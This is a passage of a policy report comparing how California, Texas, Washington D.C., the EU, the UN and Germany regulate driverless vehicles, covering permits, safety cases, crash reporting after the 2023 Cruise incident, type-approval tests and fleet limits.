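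Manufacturers therefore have to prove safety mainly through the safety case, which the 2026 rules also introduced. It must cover the vehicle's hardware, its software and how the company runs its service. The manufacturer also has to define the operating conditions, explain how the vehicle stops safely if the ADS fails, and give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicle. State law requires $5 million of cover for injuries and damage, through insurance, a bond or the company's own funds.

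A robotaxi company then needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger transport. The CPUC issues pilot permits for free rides and deployment permits for paid ones, both available with or without a safety driver. For driverless service, it also requires a plan for protecting passengers, who have no driver to turn to if they feel ill or another passenger threatens them. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) confirms that the DMV's new rules left the CPUC's requirements unchanged.

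### The Cruise case

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had permits from both agencies by August 2023. On 10 August the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Within days, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews, stalled at junctions and collided with a fire engine. At the time the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It didn't want to do either, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

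On 2 October a hit-and-run driver struck a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries. A human driver might well have hit her too, but few would then have moved the car without checking where she was.

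Cruise staff met the DMV the next day and played a video of the crash. By the DMV's account, the video ended when the taxi first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video at the meeting. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, but a poor internet connection had probably stopped officials from seeing all of it. The firm did not find that staff had intended to deceive anyone. This is a fairly weak defence, because Cruise staff knew about the dragging before the meeting and could have told the officials.

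The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing both the danger to the public and the misrepresentation. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country two days later and in November recalled 950 cars to correct the software. The penalties came in 2024:

- The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding information.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's crash reports had left out the dragging.
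- Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 criminal fine, and Cruise admitted submitting a false report.

These add up to about $2.1 million, which is trivial next to the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise never regained permission to operate in California without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, keeping the technology for its driver assistance system, Super Cruise.

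The DMV had depended on Cruise to describe the crash, and it discovered the omission only because another agency had better information. The all-or-nothing sanction made the problem worse, because a company that could lose its whole business over one crash has a strong reason to say as little as possible about it. But the sanction also showed every other permit holder how severely concealment can be punished, so it probably did some good.

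### What California changed

The 2026 rules let the DMV stop short of suspension and instead cut a company's fleet, shrink its service area, limit its hours, speed or weather conditions, or require a person in the vehicle. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing that it has fixed the problem. The DMV could have used these powers in August 2023 to order the cut in Cruise's fleet and tailor it to the streets where the cars were causing trouble.

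California's new rules also require companies with deployment permits to send the DMV crash reports in the federal format, which they previously sent voluntarily. This requirement will remain even if NHTSA drops its own reporting order. California also collects the total miles each fleet drives, which the federal order does not require.

The DMV has dropped its best-known statistic, the "disengagement" report, which counted how often a test vehicle left automated mode because of a failure or a danger. In its place, companies must report:

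- **System failures** that stop the ADS from driving reliably.
- **Immobilisations**, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. The report must give the duration and state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks.
- **Hard braking** at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, if the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed.

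The immobilisation reports are useful because the DMV had been learning about stranded cars from social media and the news. Sudden braking also deserves attention, since rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. But the braking reports are less useful, because the requirement covers only vehicles on testing permits and only roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Most streets in San Francisco have lower limits, and Waymo's commercial fleet there is past the testing stage.

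The rules also cover staff who support the vehicles from a distance. Remote drivers steer or brake the vehicle, while remote assistants advise the ADS when it encounters something it can't handle. Both need training and a valid driving licence. The DMV told the committee that a foreign licence counts, so a company can base these staff outside the United States. Remote drivers of heavy lorries must observe the usual limit of 11 hours' driving in a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of taxis have no such limit.

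### Notices without a fine

California law had no clear equivalent of a traffic ticket for a car without a driver, so the legislature passed AB 1777 in 2024, after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. An officer who sees an automated vehicle break a traffic law can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, leaving it in the vehicle with the registration papers. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. The DMV can then request video and data on the car's speed, steering and braking.

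The California Assembly Transportation Committee identifies two weaknesses. The law sets no penalty for a notice, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose their licence. The police also don't have to send the DMV a copy, and it is unclear how they would check that the company has sent one. The law, which followed the Cruise case, therefore still relies on the company to report its own violation. Requiring police to send a duplicate would fix this at almost no cost.

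AB 1777 is much stronger on emergencies. Companies must staff a telephone line for emergency crews whenever their vehicles are on the road, and answer within 30 seconds. During a power cut in December 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers spent up to 53 minutes on hold to Waymo. Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Kevin Mullin's federal bill would apply similar limits nationwide.

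The DMV put some of its rules into effect immediately and is phasing in others. The police notices and the emergency line were in force by 1 July 2026.

### Driverless lorries in California

Until April 2026, California banned automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, which kept driverless freight out of the state. The new rules allow heavy lorries after 500,000 miles of testing with a driver and another 500,000 without one. Only 100,000 miles of each stage must be in California, so a company can count much of the testing it has done in Texas or Arizona.

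The DMV still excludes hazardous materials, bulk liquids, oversized loads and household removals. Driverless lorries must keep to approved routes. They can use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between places such as depots, warehouses and fuel stations. Buses of up to about 14,000 pounds and 15 passengers are also eligible if a public body or university runs them.

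Aurora and its competitor Kodiak were among the first companies approved for testing, according to *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026). Teamsters California (2026), part of a union that represents many lorry drivers, had already announced on 5 August that it was suing the DMV, alleging that the agency circumvented state law when it made the rules. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Jenkins, 2026) describes the wider dispute, in which the industry expects driverless lorries to save lives and ease a shortage of drivers, while critics fear for safety and jobs. The mileage requirement partly serves both sides, since it keeps people in the cabs for the first stage of testing but does not limit job losses afterwards.

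### Texas: permission by declaration

Texas authorised automated vehicles in 2017 and for years required little of the companies that ran them. A 2021 law, summarised in TxDOT's *Current Texas laws*, exempted vehicles designed to run only on an ADS from state equipment rules meant for human drivers. A company could start a driverless taxi service without applying for a special state permit.

This changed with Senate Bill 2807, which the legislature passed in 2025. Since 28 May 2026 a company has needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. Private owners don't need one for personal use. The Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* lists what an applicant must declare about each vehicle:

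- It can obey Texas traffic law.
- It has a recording device.
- Its ADS complies with federal law.
- It can reach a safe condition if the ADS fails.
- It has a Texas title and registration.
- It has the insurance that the law requires for its type and use.

The company must also certify that it has given the state police a plan for emergency crews. The department must approve any complete application, and no official examines how the vehicle drives. The declaration about federal law is a weaker assurance than it seems, because no federal standard covers driving competence. But Texas can use this written statement against a company whose cars later fail to stop for school buses or traffic lights.

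The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) shows that Texas law is clearer than California's about who answers for a violation. The ADS is legally the vehicle's operator, but any citation goes to the authorisation holder, or to the owner if the vehicle has no authorisation. An illegal turn by a driverless taxi can therefore lead to an ordinary traffic ticket in Texas, while in California it leads to a notice with no set penalty. In Texas, running a commercial driverless service without authorisation is a criminal offence, and each day counts as a separate offence. A company that sells driverless rides through an app is also legally a ride-hailing company, so it needs the state's ride-hailing permit too.

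Withdrawing permission is slower. The department can act on safety grounds only if a vehicle is unsafe and its operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. It must first send the company its evidence and allow a reasonable time for repairs. If the company doesn't fix the problem, the department issues a decision, but the suspension takes effect only after the company has had ten days to request a review and the department has had ten more to complete it. The company can then demand a hearing, and if the hearing doesn't take place within 60 days, the authorisation returns automatically.

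The department can, however, suspend a company immediately for failing to update its paperwork. Oddly, this means a missing document can take a fleet off the road faster than a dangerous software fault. The slower procedure for safety faults protects companies from a hasty decision after one well-publicised crash, and the police can still enforce traffic law in the meantime. But after a crash like the one in San Francisco, Texas would have to rely on the company to stop voluntarily or on NHTSA to intervene.

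| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for paid driverless rides | DMV and CPUC permits | Texas DMV authorisation and a ride-hailing permit |
| Testing required | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then 50,000 without | None |
| Evidence of safety | Safety case | Declarations by the company |
| Insurance for a robotaxi | $5 million | As for ride-hailing, $1 million during a ride |
| Traffic violations | Notice to the manufacturer, with no set penalty | Citation to the authorisation holder |
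| Grounds for restricting a service | Unreasonable risk, or failure to follow the rules | Serious injury has occurred or is likely, or paperwork is out of date |

### What cities cannot do

In January 2023, well before the Cruise crash, San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's plan for commercial service throughout the city. It cited emergency calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic for between a few minutes and several hours. The reports were concentrated downtown, on bus and cycle routes and on the streets with the most serious crashes. The authority thought that most stops went unreported, since they often happened late at night and few people would call 911 about a stopped car. Seven months later, the CPUC approved expansion for both Waymo and Cruise.

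The city could describe the problem but had no power to limit the number of cars or keep them off the busiest streets. AB 1777 has since given its emergency officials control over an area during an incident, but this doesn't help with everyday congestion. According to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie took office as a supporter of Waymo's growth, but after traffic jams on 4 July 2026 he turned to Congress and backed Mullin's bill.

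Texas cities have even less influence. State law forbids them from franchising or otherwise regulating the operation of automated vehicles, though they can still enforce ordinary traffic law and collect information. Austin publishes a dashboard of incidents but Houston does not, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The same report describes a Waymo car that tried to enter a Houston carpool lane the wrong way in March and another that drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April. Either incident could have caused a serious injury, so the state could plausibly have acted under its new law. A car that blocks a junction is less likely to meet the law's threshold. The Texas DMV warns that it is unlikely to act in cases below that threshold, and the city has no power to act instead.

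### The District of Columbia's failed bill

Washington, D.C., has no state government above it, so its council, subject to review by Congress, can write the kind of rules that San Francisco and Austin cannot. The District currently allows only testing with an operator on board (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026, *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns*). On 1 May 2026, Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transport committee, and two colleagues introduced a bill to permit commercial driverless service.

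The first version of the D.C. bill limited each operator to 200 vehicles until 2028. After that, an operator could apply for more if it had a plan to park its cars legally, reduce empty trips and serve all eight of the city's wards, according to *B26 0684 Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026). Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warned that the bill's high fees and restrictions could complicate deployment.

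Allen's revised version, dated 9 November, made entry cheaper but the limit on growth much stricter. Rogers (2026) reports in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* that the application fee fell from $1 million to $15,000, and that a charge of $750 per vehicle replaced a $5 million permit fee. An operator with 200 cars would have paid $165,000 to enter the market instead of $6 million. The per-mile fee fell by half, to 7.5 cents. But the cap of 200 vehicles per operator became permanent unless the council passed a new law, and a second cap limited the city to 800 vehicles in total.

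Waymo alone had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco in September, and Rogers estimates that charging, cleaning and repairs might keep a third of a fleet off the road at any time. A 200-car service would probably have meant long waits at busy hours, particularly if the operator had to cover every ward fairly. The cap would have made congestion easier to control, but it would have applied regardless of a company's safety record.

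Beyond traffic rules, the District's bill would have let ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively and required 20% of each fleet to be wheelchair-accessible by 2034. Texas, by contrast, exempted companies that use automated vehicles from its accessibility pilot programme for ride-hailing. The District's bill would also have made the operator the legal driver and presumed that the ADS was in control if it had been active in the 30 seconds before a crash, so an injured person would not have had to argue about whether the software switched off just before the impact.

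The committee voted the bill down on 12 November (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Rogers did not expect paid rides before 2028 even if the council had passed it. Some residents had wanted tighter limits and companies had wanted looser ones, but driverless commercial service remains illegal in the District.

### The case for state rules

There are good reasons not to let every city write its own rules. Waymo's service area around San Francisco covers more than 330 square miles, while the city covers about 47. If each municipality set its own fleet cap, fees and safety tests, a driverless taxi might have to stop at a city boundary. Few cities could afford engineers who can judge a safety case, and a council might use safety as an excuse to protect local taxi drivers from competition. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026),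 a research review for the District, found similar objections to rules that differ between states, and some of the work it covers recommends a uniform statute that every state could adopt.

These arguments are strongest for driving safety, because a system that fails to notice pedestrians is dangerous in any city. They are weaker for kerb space, congestion and access for emergency crews, which depend on local streets. California lets local officials close an area in an emergency but has not given them similar power over everyday traffic, although Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their miles in the state without a passenger. A city could charge for those empty miles or restrict them at rush hour without assessing the driving software.

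## The European Union: type approval of automated driving and its limits

California and Texas license companies to run driverless vehicles, while the EU starts with approval of the automated driving system (ADS) and leaves member states to regulate its use on the road. The technical rules are detailed, but a company that satisfies them can register only 1,500 vehicles of a type each year across the EU, unless the system only parks the car.

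### What the 2022 regulation covers

Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which the European Commission adopted in August 2022, applies to three uses:

- carrying people or goods within a predefined area, as a robotaxi does in a city
- carrying them along a predefined route with fixed end points, such as a lorry route between two warehouses
- automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself

The 2022 regulation offers no route to approval for a private car that drives itself wherever its owner wants to go. Automated lane-keeping systems come under a separate UN rule, Regulation No. 157. A vehicle with a driver's seat can qualify under the 2022 regulation, but it may switch between manual and automated driving only when stationary. This avoids disputes over the seconds in which a Level 3 system hands control back to the driver while the vehicle is moving.

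The regulation also restricts what human operators can do. An operator in the vehicle or in a remote centre may tell the ADS to stop or change its route, and may confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is stationary. The operator may not drive, whereas California allows remote drivers who steer and brake.

### Operating conditions and the safety concept

A company seeking approval for a driverless taxi in one part of a city first defines the operating conditions, and the automated driving system must detect when they no longer hold. If the company has excluded snow and it starts to snow, the taxi must warn any operator and stop in the safest place it can find, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

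Narrow operating conditions make approval easier, because the authority skips any test scenario that falls outside them. They also make the service less useful. A taxi that stops whenever the weather changes can block a street, so the tests have to confirm that the vehicle doesn't disrupt traffic by stopping too often.

The company must then explain its safety concept, the measures that keep the vehicle safe both when a part fails and when everything works but the ADS misreads the road. This explanation is close to a safety case. The company must show that the taxi poses no more risk overall than a manually driven vehicle in a similar service. It must show the same for each safety-relevant scenario, so excellent driving on main roads cannot make up for dangerous turns at junctions.

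The regulation gives a possible target of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on EU crash data, but manufacturers may use a different measure. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, would need almost 23 years to cover ten million hours, so no company can realistically prove on the road that it meets this target before approval. The evidence has to come mostly from simulation, tests of particular situations and analysis of what could go wrong.

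If the ADS cannot avoid endangering someone, it must not weigh people's lives by personal characteristics such as age, or prioritize passengers over people outside the vehicle.

The authority inspects the company's confidential analysis, often at its offices, and spot-checks whether the argument is logical and whether the engineers have built what the documents describe. It does not repeat all of the company's work. After approval, the manufacturer remains responsible for the safety of the ADS throughout its life.

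### The audit and the tests

The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, the processes it uses to design the ADS, track faults, control suppliers and respond to incidents. A company that passes receives a certificate valid for up to three years. The German authority requires this certificate before granting a small-series approval, according to KBA's *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*. A manufacturer that loses the certificate can also lose its vehicle approval.

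Auditing a company's procedures suits software better than inspecting a finished car once, because the software will change after the inspection. But a company can follow good procedures and still build a poor product, so the approval authority must also test the vehicle. It cannot grant approval on simulation alone and must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests.

Some tests have precise thresholds. At up to 60 km/h in town, the taxi must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at 5 km/h, or a cyclist at 15 km/h. If something hides the person until the last moment, the taxi need only reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The regulation also requires anticipatory driving near hidden pedestrians, but it doesn't specify how much the taxi should slow down beforehand.

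For a vehicle that cuts in ahead, a formula determines which collisions the ADS must avoid. The time to collision is how long the two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed. The ADS must prevent the crash if this time, at the moment of the cut-in, is more than:

*v* / 2*β* + *ρ* + *τ* / 2

Here *v* is the difference in speed, *β* is the maximum braking, *ρ* is the delay before braking starts and *τ* is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a taxi closing at 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second), the regulation's assumed values are braking of 6 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.1 seconds and a build-up of 0.3 seconds, so the threshold is 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds.

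A shuttle with standing passengers has a threshold of 3.63 seconds because the regulation assumes that it brakes at only 2.4 metres per second squared in this situation. The regulation therefore requires a taxi to avoid some collisions that the shuttle is not required to avoid. This is a reasonable compromise because harder braking could injure the shuttle's passengers.

Other tests cover roadworks, police stop signals and harmless objects such as manhole covers. The vehicle must not brake sharply for the harmless objects. The authority also introduces artificial faults to see how the ADS responds. It chooses the combinations of speed, road curve and target position itself, which makes it harder for a company to tune its software to a known test. American regulators will face the same problem of companies tuning software to the test under their planned competence standard.

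Simulation may be the weakest part of the assessment. A manufacturer must document its models, compare their results with physical tests and estimate their errors. It must also justify its confidence in the people who run the models, but the authority may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of their expertise with its own. This restriction is odd because so much of the safety evidence depends on those people.

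### Recording and reporting

Once in service, the ADS must record when it starts or stops driving, asks a remote operator for help, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or comes to a safe stop. Each entry includes the time, position and software version. The regulation recommends storage for about six months of use, and the data in a car must survive a severe crash. EU and national law determine who can see the data. California's DMV would have found such a record useful after the Cruise crash, when it depended on the company's account.

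Under the regulation, an ADS should also stop the vehicle and reach a safe condition after a crash, and it cannot resume normal driving until its own checks or an operator confirm that this is safe. This rule might not have prevented the injuries in San Francisco, because the Cruise taxi's software had misclassified the collision. Requiring human confirmation before any further movement would be safer, but would leave more cars standing in traffic after minor bumps.

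Manufacturers must report safety-critical events to the authorities and the Commission without delay. They have a month to report other serious problems that need correcting, such as a vehicle driving outside its operating conditions. Each year they must show that the ADS still performs as well as it did in the original assessment, normally with figures per hour or kilometre. Authorities can therefore compare rates between fleets, which researchers cannot do from American federal crash reports alone.

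### The limit of 1,500

The EU has long had a small-series scheme for manufacturers that build few vehicles and cannot reasonably meet every rule written for mass production. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022) opened this scheme to fully automated vehicles. According to the UK government's *EM on EU delegated regulation updating road vehicle approval framework*, the same act set the limit at 1,500 a year for automated buses and for lorries over 3.5 tonnes.

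The Commission wanted a "progressive but quick introduction" of automated driving, but driverless vehicles needed exemptions from some existing vehicle rules. Small-series approval solved that legal problem and let the first ones reach the market while officials worked on rules for unlimited production. The Commission planned to adopt those rules by July 2024 but missed that date. In the version of the regulation consolidated on 24 March 2026, parking was still the only use with specifications written for large-scale production.

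The European limit of 1,500 registrations a year is much more restrictive than the American cap of 2,500, which doesn't apply to Waymo's cars. A robotaxi counts towards the European limit even if it has a steering wheel and pedals. Waymo plans to add about 16,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, which would take more than ten years under the European limit. Verne and Pony.ai could reach their European target of 2,000 vehicles in two years, so the limit probably won't hold them back at first.

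A manufacturer with two distinct vehicle types could register 1,500 of each. The draft of the 2022 act, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.6.2022* (2022), makes clear that it could also use a national approval scheme. Neither option lets a company sell one model in large numbers throughout the EU, which is what it would want most.

A good argument for starting small is that a serious flaw would show up before it reached tens of thousands of vehicles. If 1,500 taxis each drove 12 hours a day, they would drive about 6.6 million hours in a year and, at the Commission's suggested rate, cause fewer than one death. But the limit stays the same every year, however good the safety record is, even though the annual reports could support a higher limit for manufacturers with good results.

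### Parking without a limit

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed rules for automated valet parking. The European Commission explained that it had become appropriate to lift the small-series limit, "starting with" this use, because new UN requirements for steering and braking allowed self-parking cars to comply with the EU's ordinary rules for whole vehicles. Low speeds also help, since a car in a garage can usually stop within a short distance.

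The car may not exceed 30 km/h while parking itself, and it must avoid every collision with a person or object that enters its path. This collision requirement is stricter than the one for public roads, which allows for unavoidable collisions. If the manufacturer has ruled out passengers, the system must not operate with a person or animal inside. The manufacturer is responsible for compliance even when sensors in another company's garage guide the car.

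In the tests, an assessor places the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path, including behind curves and on ramps. The regulation defines this as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and lets the manufacturer specify it. This is somewhat circular, because a system that detects objects poorly could face an easier test. The authority should require an object no larger than a small child, particularly because the original regulation calls for special attention to children and prams in car parks.

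According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), this regulation, in force since 24 March, removed the limit. A second act, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), was also needed to add valet parking to the list of systems for vehicles in unlimited production, so that manufacturers could apply. The Commission published it on 2 June, and it took effect 20 days later. It did not add robotaxis, shuttles or driverless lorries to the list.

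### The two UN regulations

The UN rules of June 2026 follow much the same approach as the EU regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must validate the ADS through simulation, track tests and driving in real traffic. But the UN rules depend less on fixed thresholds like the EU's cut-in formula. According to session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), they rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

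The forum adopted the rules in two votes because its members belong to two treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in the first vote, and all of them supported the rules. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under this agreement, whose parties recognise one another's type approvals.

Self-certification produces no official approval for other countries to recognise. The United States, Canada and China are outside the 1958 agreement. They were among 13 countries that approved the parallel Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement, which aligns technical rules but does not require countries to recognise each other's decisions.

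| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
| Who confirms compliance | An approval authority | Depends on national law; the manufacturer in the United States |
| Recognition abroad | Yes, among countries that apply it | No |
| Start date | Expected in January 2027 | When each country puts it into national law |

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the parties on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which looks unlikely after a unanimous vote. A country can accept the regulation but choose not to apply it when it takes effect.

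François Guichard, the secretary of the UN working party that drafted the rules, told Xinhua that the framework would break a decade-long deadlock (*UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026). His prediction is optimistic for the United States, because NHTSA's own standards must still use objective tests despite American support in Geneva.

Regulation No. 185 would not remove the EU's limit by itself either. It covers approval of the ADS, but a manufacturer also needs approval for the rest of the vehicle, and many of the rules for that are still written for vehicles with a driver. Expert groups have submitted 92 proposals to adapt 88 existing regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and they concluded that urban shuttles and delivery robots might eventually need their own vehicle categories. The Commission would still have to open unlimited approval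 to robotaxis, as it did for parking.

Some difficult topics remain outstanding, including software updates and a review of how countries recognise one another's approvals (GlobalAutoRegs). Recognising an approval takes more trust when it rests on one authority's opinion of a long safety argument than when it rests on a measured braking distance. If a weak authority approved a bad system, other authorities would have to accept it or find grounds to challenge it.

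The definition of a road user is unsettled. The organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals, and some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. The draft already listed animal behaviour that an ADS may encounter, so the dispute was about how much protection animals should get rather than whether the system should detect animals such as deer.

### What approval does not allow

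Even with an EU approval, an operator needs national permission to run a service. The 2022 regulation leaves traffic rules and the safety of local transport services to member states, and it does not require them to designate any area or route. A company could therefore have approval for a taxi designed for a predefined area but no area where it is allowed to operate.

*Implementation of EU 2022/1426*, a report for the Commission, describes the EU as the first market with "a complete and unambiguous legislative framework" for these vehicles. "Complete" is hard to defend, because the report also says that member states should amend their own laws to accommodate them. Germany and France have passed national operating laws, but a company cannot assume that an arrangement accepted in one country will be accepted in the other.

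DG GROW, the Commission's department for industry, listed tests before deployment, transport licences and remote control centres among the matters for national or local authorities in slides from 2024. The ADS must also comply with the traffic rules of each country where it operates. A manufacturer that expands from the Netherlands to Belgium may have to adapt its software and apply for new permission.

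This division has an advantage over the Texas system, because a country can give its cities a say over routes and kerb space without asking them to judge the software. But each of the 27 governments can also delay a service for its own reasons. A single EU operating permit would be faster for companies, but it would give the Commission power over local streets that it knows little about.

### Testbeds and cities

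The Commission has tried to reduce these differences without taking over national powers. Its Industrial Action Plan for the European automotive sector, published in March 2025, promised at least three large cross-border testbeds from 2026. DG GROW had already found that barriers to cross-border tests hinder deployment. A company that wants to test an automated lorry between Rotterdam and Duisburg, for example, has to satisfy both Dutch and German authorities.

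To address this problem, transport ministers signed a declaration on 8 June 2026 promising to coordinate permits. If they do, companies could submit much of the same evidence in each country. That would help freight and long motorway routes most. It would help robotaxis less, since they can operate for years without leaving one city, and it would not raise the limit on registrations.

The Commission's Autonomous Drive Ambition Cities (ADACities) initiative focuses on urban services and seeks to involve cities that want automated vehicles on their streets. This is a sensible way to find willing partners, but local support cannot replace a national permit where the law requires one. The initiative will be most useful if the cities publish comparable results on safety, congestion and empty trips, since a successful demonstration on a carefully chosen route is weak evidence of how a service would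 work elsewhere in the city.

### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in 2026. Despite its name, this is a Level 2 driver assistance system and not an ADS, so neither the 2022 regulation nor the limit of 1,500 applies to it.

Such systems come under UN Regulation No. 171, which Delegated Regulation 2026/1188 added to the EU's list for unlimited production. In November 2025 Tesla announced that it would also seek exemptions for features that went beyond the existing rules, such as lane changes that the car starts by itself while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

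The legal basis for an exemption is Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, the EU's main law on type approval. It exists for new technology that conflicts with current rules. The manufacturer must explain the conflict and provide test results to show that its product is at least as safe as the rules require. One country's decision can then spread in stages:

1. The national authority may grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country, and must inform the Commission and the other member states.
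2. Any other member state may accept the provisional approval for its own territory.
3. The Commission decides whether to authorise the approval for the whole EU, after a committee of member states votes on the proposal. A positive vote needs at least 55% of the states, representing 65% of the EU's population.
4. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later.

A manufacturer can therefore start with the authority it expects to be most receptive and build support from there. No other country has to accept an Article 39 exemption before the Commission authorises it, which limits this loophole. But the first authority still has a lot of influence, because it has seen the tests and spoken to the engineers, while most of the others have only its file. Each country that accepts the approval also makes a later refusal more awkward.

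The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group based in Brussels, objected to the Dutch approval. The general problem with supervised systems is that people are poor at watching a machine that rarely makes mistakes. Drivers stay alert when they have to correct the system every few minutes, but they may be looking at a phone if it needs correction only once a month. Supporters can respond that cameras monitor the driver's attention and that people in ordinary cars also look at their phones.

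Test drives cannot settle this disagreement, because trained test drivers know they have to pay attention. Crash rates among ordinary owners, compared with those of similar cars on the same kinds of road, would be better evidence. But Article 39 requires proof of equivalent safety before those owners have used the exempted features in Europe, so the first authority has to rely on the manufacturer's tests and on experience from countries with different roads and traffic laws.

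## Germany and France: national operating laws and national strategies

Germany and France both passed laws in 2021 on where and how driverless vehicles may operate. Both countries allow driverless services only in places that have been checked in advance. In Germany, one authority approves the vehicle and another approves the roads. In France, the organiser of a transport service has to justify the whole system, including its route, to an independent assessor.

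### Germany's three permits

The German Act on autonomous driving dates from July 2021. Lawmakers intended it to apply until the EU had its own rules. A detailed ordinance followed in 2022. According to a Bundestag paper, the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's 16 states, approved it on 20 May subject to some changes, and it took effect on 1 July.

A company that wants to run a driverless shuttle has to complete three steps:

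1. **Operating permit.** The manufacturer applies to the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal vehicle authority, which checks whether the vehicle meets the Act's technical requirements. EU type approval now offers another way to clear the vehicle itself.
2. **Operating area.** The authority responsible under state law decides whether the vehicle can drive safely on the particular roads where the company wants to use it.
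3. **Registration.** The local registration office admits each vehicle to traffic, as it does with ordinary cars.

To carry paying passengers, the company also needs a licence under passenger transport law, as Kizilirmak (2026), in *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, points out.

Germany's technical requirements resemble the EU's. A committee amendment published by the Bundestag added a requirement that passengers, as well as remote staff, be able to switch the system off.

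The same amendment authorised the federal motorway company to approve operating areas on federally managed trunk roads. A driverless lorry travelling from a factory to a port by motorway may therefore need approval from both a state authority and the motorway company.

Approving the vehicle and the roads separately makes sense because federal engineers can judge the sensors once for the whole country, while local officials know which junctions flood or have confusing tram signals. But local officials can't easily judge a junction without knowing what the vehicle can do, so they may repeat much of the federal assessment. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a paper from the German digital industry's trade association, calls for an end to duplicate checks and for clearer responsibilities. Officials have had a common guide to assessing operating areas only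 since 2024, three years after the Act.

### The manufacturer, the keeper and the technical supervisor

Because the vehicle has no driver, the Act divides a driver's work among three parties. The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle's electronics and radio links against attack, write an operating manual and train the people who will run the vehicle. If it discovers tampering with a vehicle, it must tell the KBA and take action.

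The keeper, usually the company that runs the service, must maintain the automated driving system, carry out an extended check before each day's driving, store data on events such as remote interventions, and provide a technical supervisor.

The technical supervisor is a person, usually in a control centre, who can switch off the automated system or approve a manoeuvre but does not drive. Suppose a delivery van blocks a lane and a driverless shuttle can pass only by crossing a solid white line. The shuttle stops, proposes a route around the van and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge whether it is safe. If the supervisor agrees, the shuttle carries out the manoeuvre itself. It must not carry out a manoeuvre the supervisor suggests if it calculates that doing so would endanger someone.

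The supervisor doesn't have to watch every vehicle all the time, so one person can look after several. A driverless service needs this to be economical, because employing one supervisor per shuttle would save little on wages. But dozens of vehicles may need help at once if a power cut disables the traffic lights across a district, and the law doesn't limit how many vehicles one supervisor can oversee.

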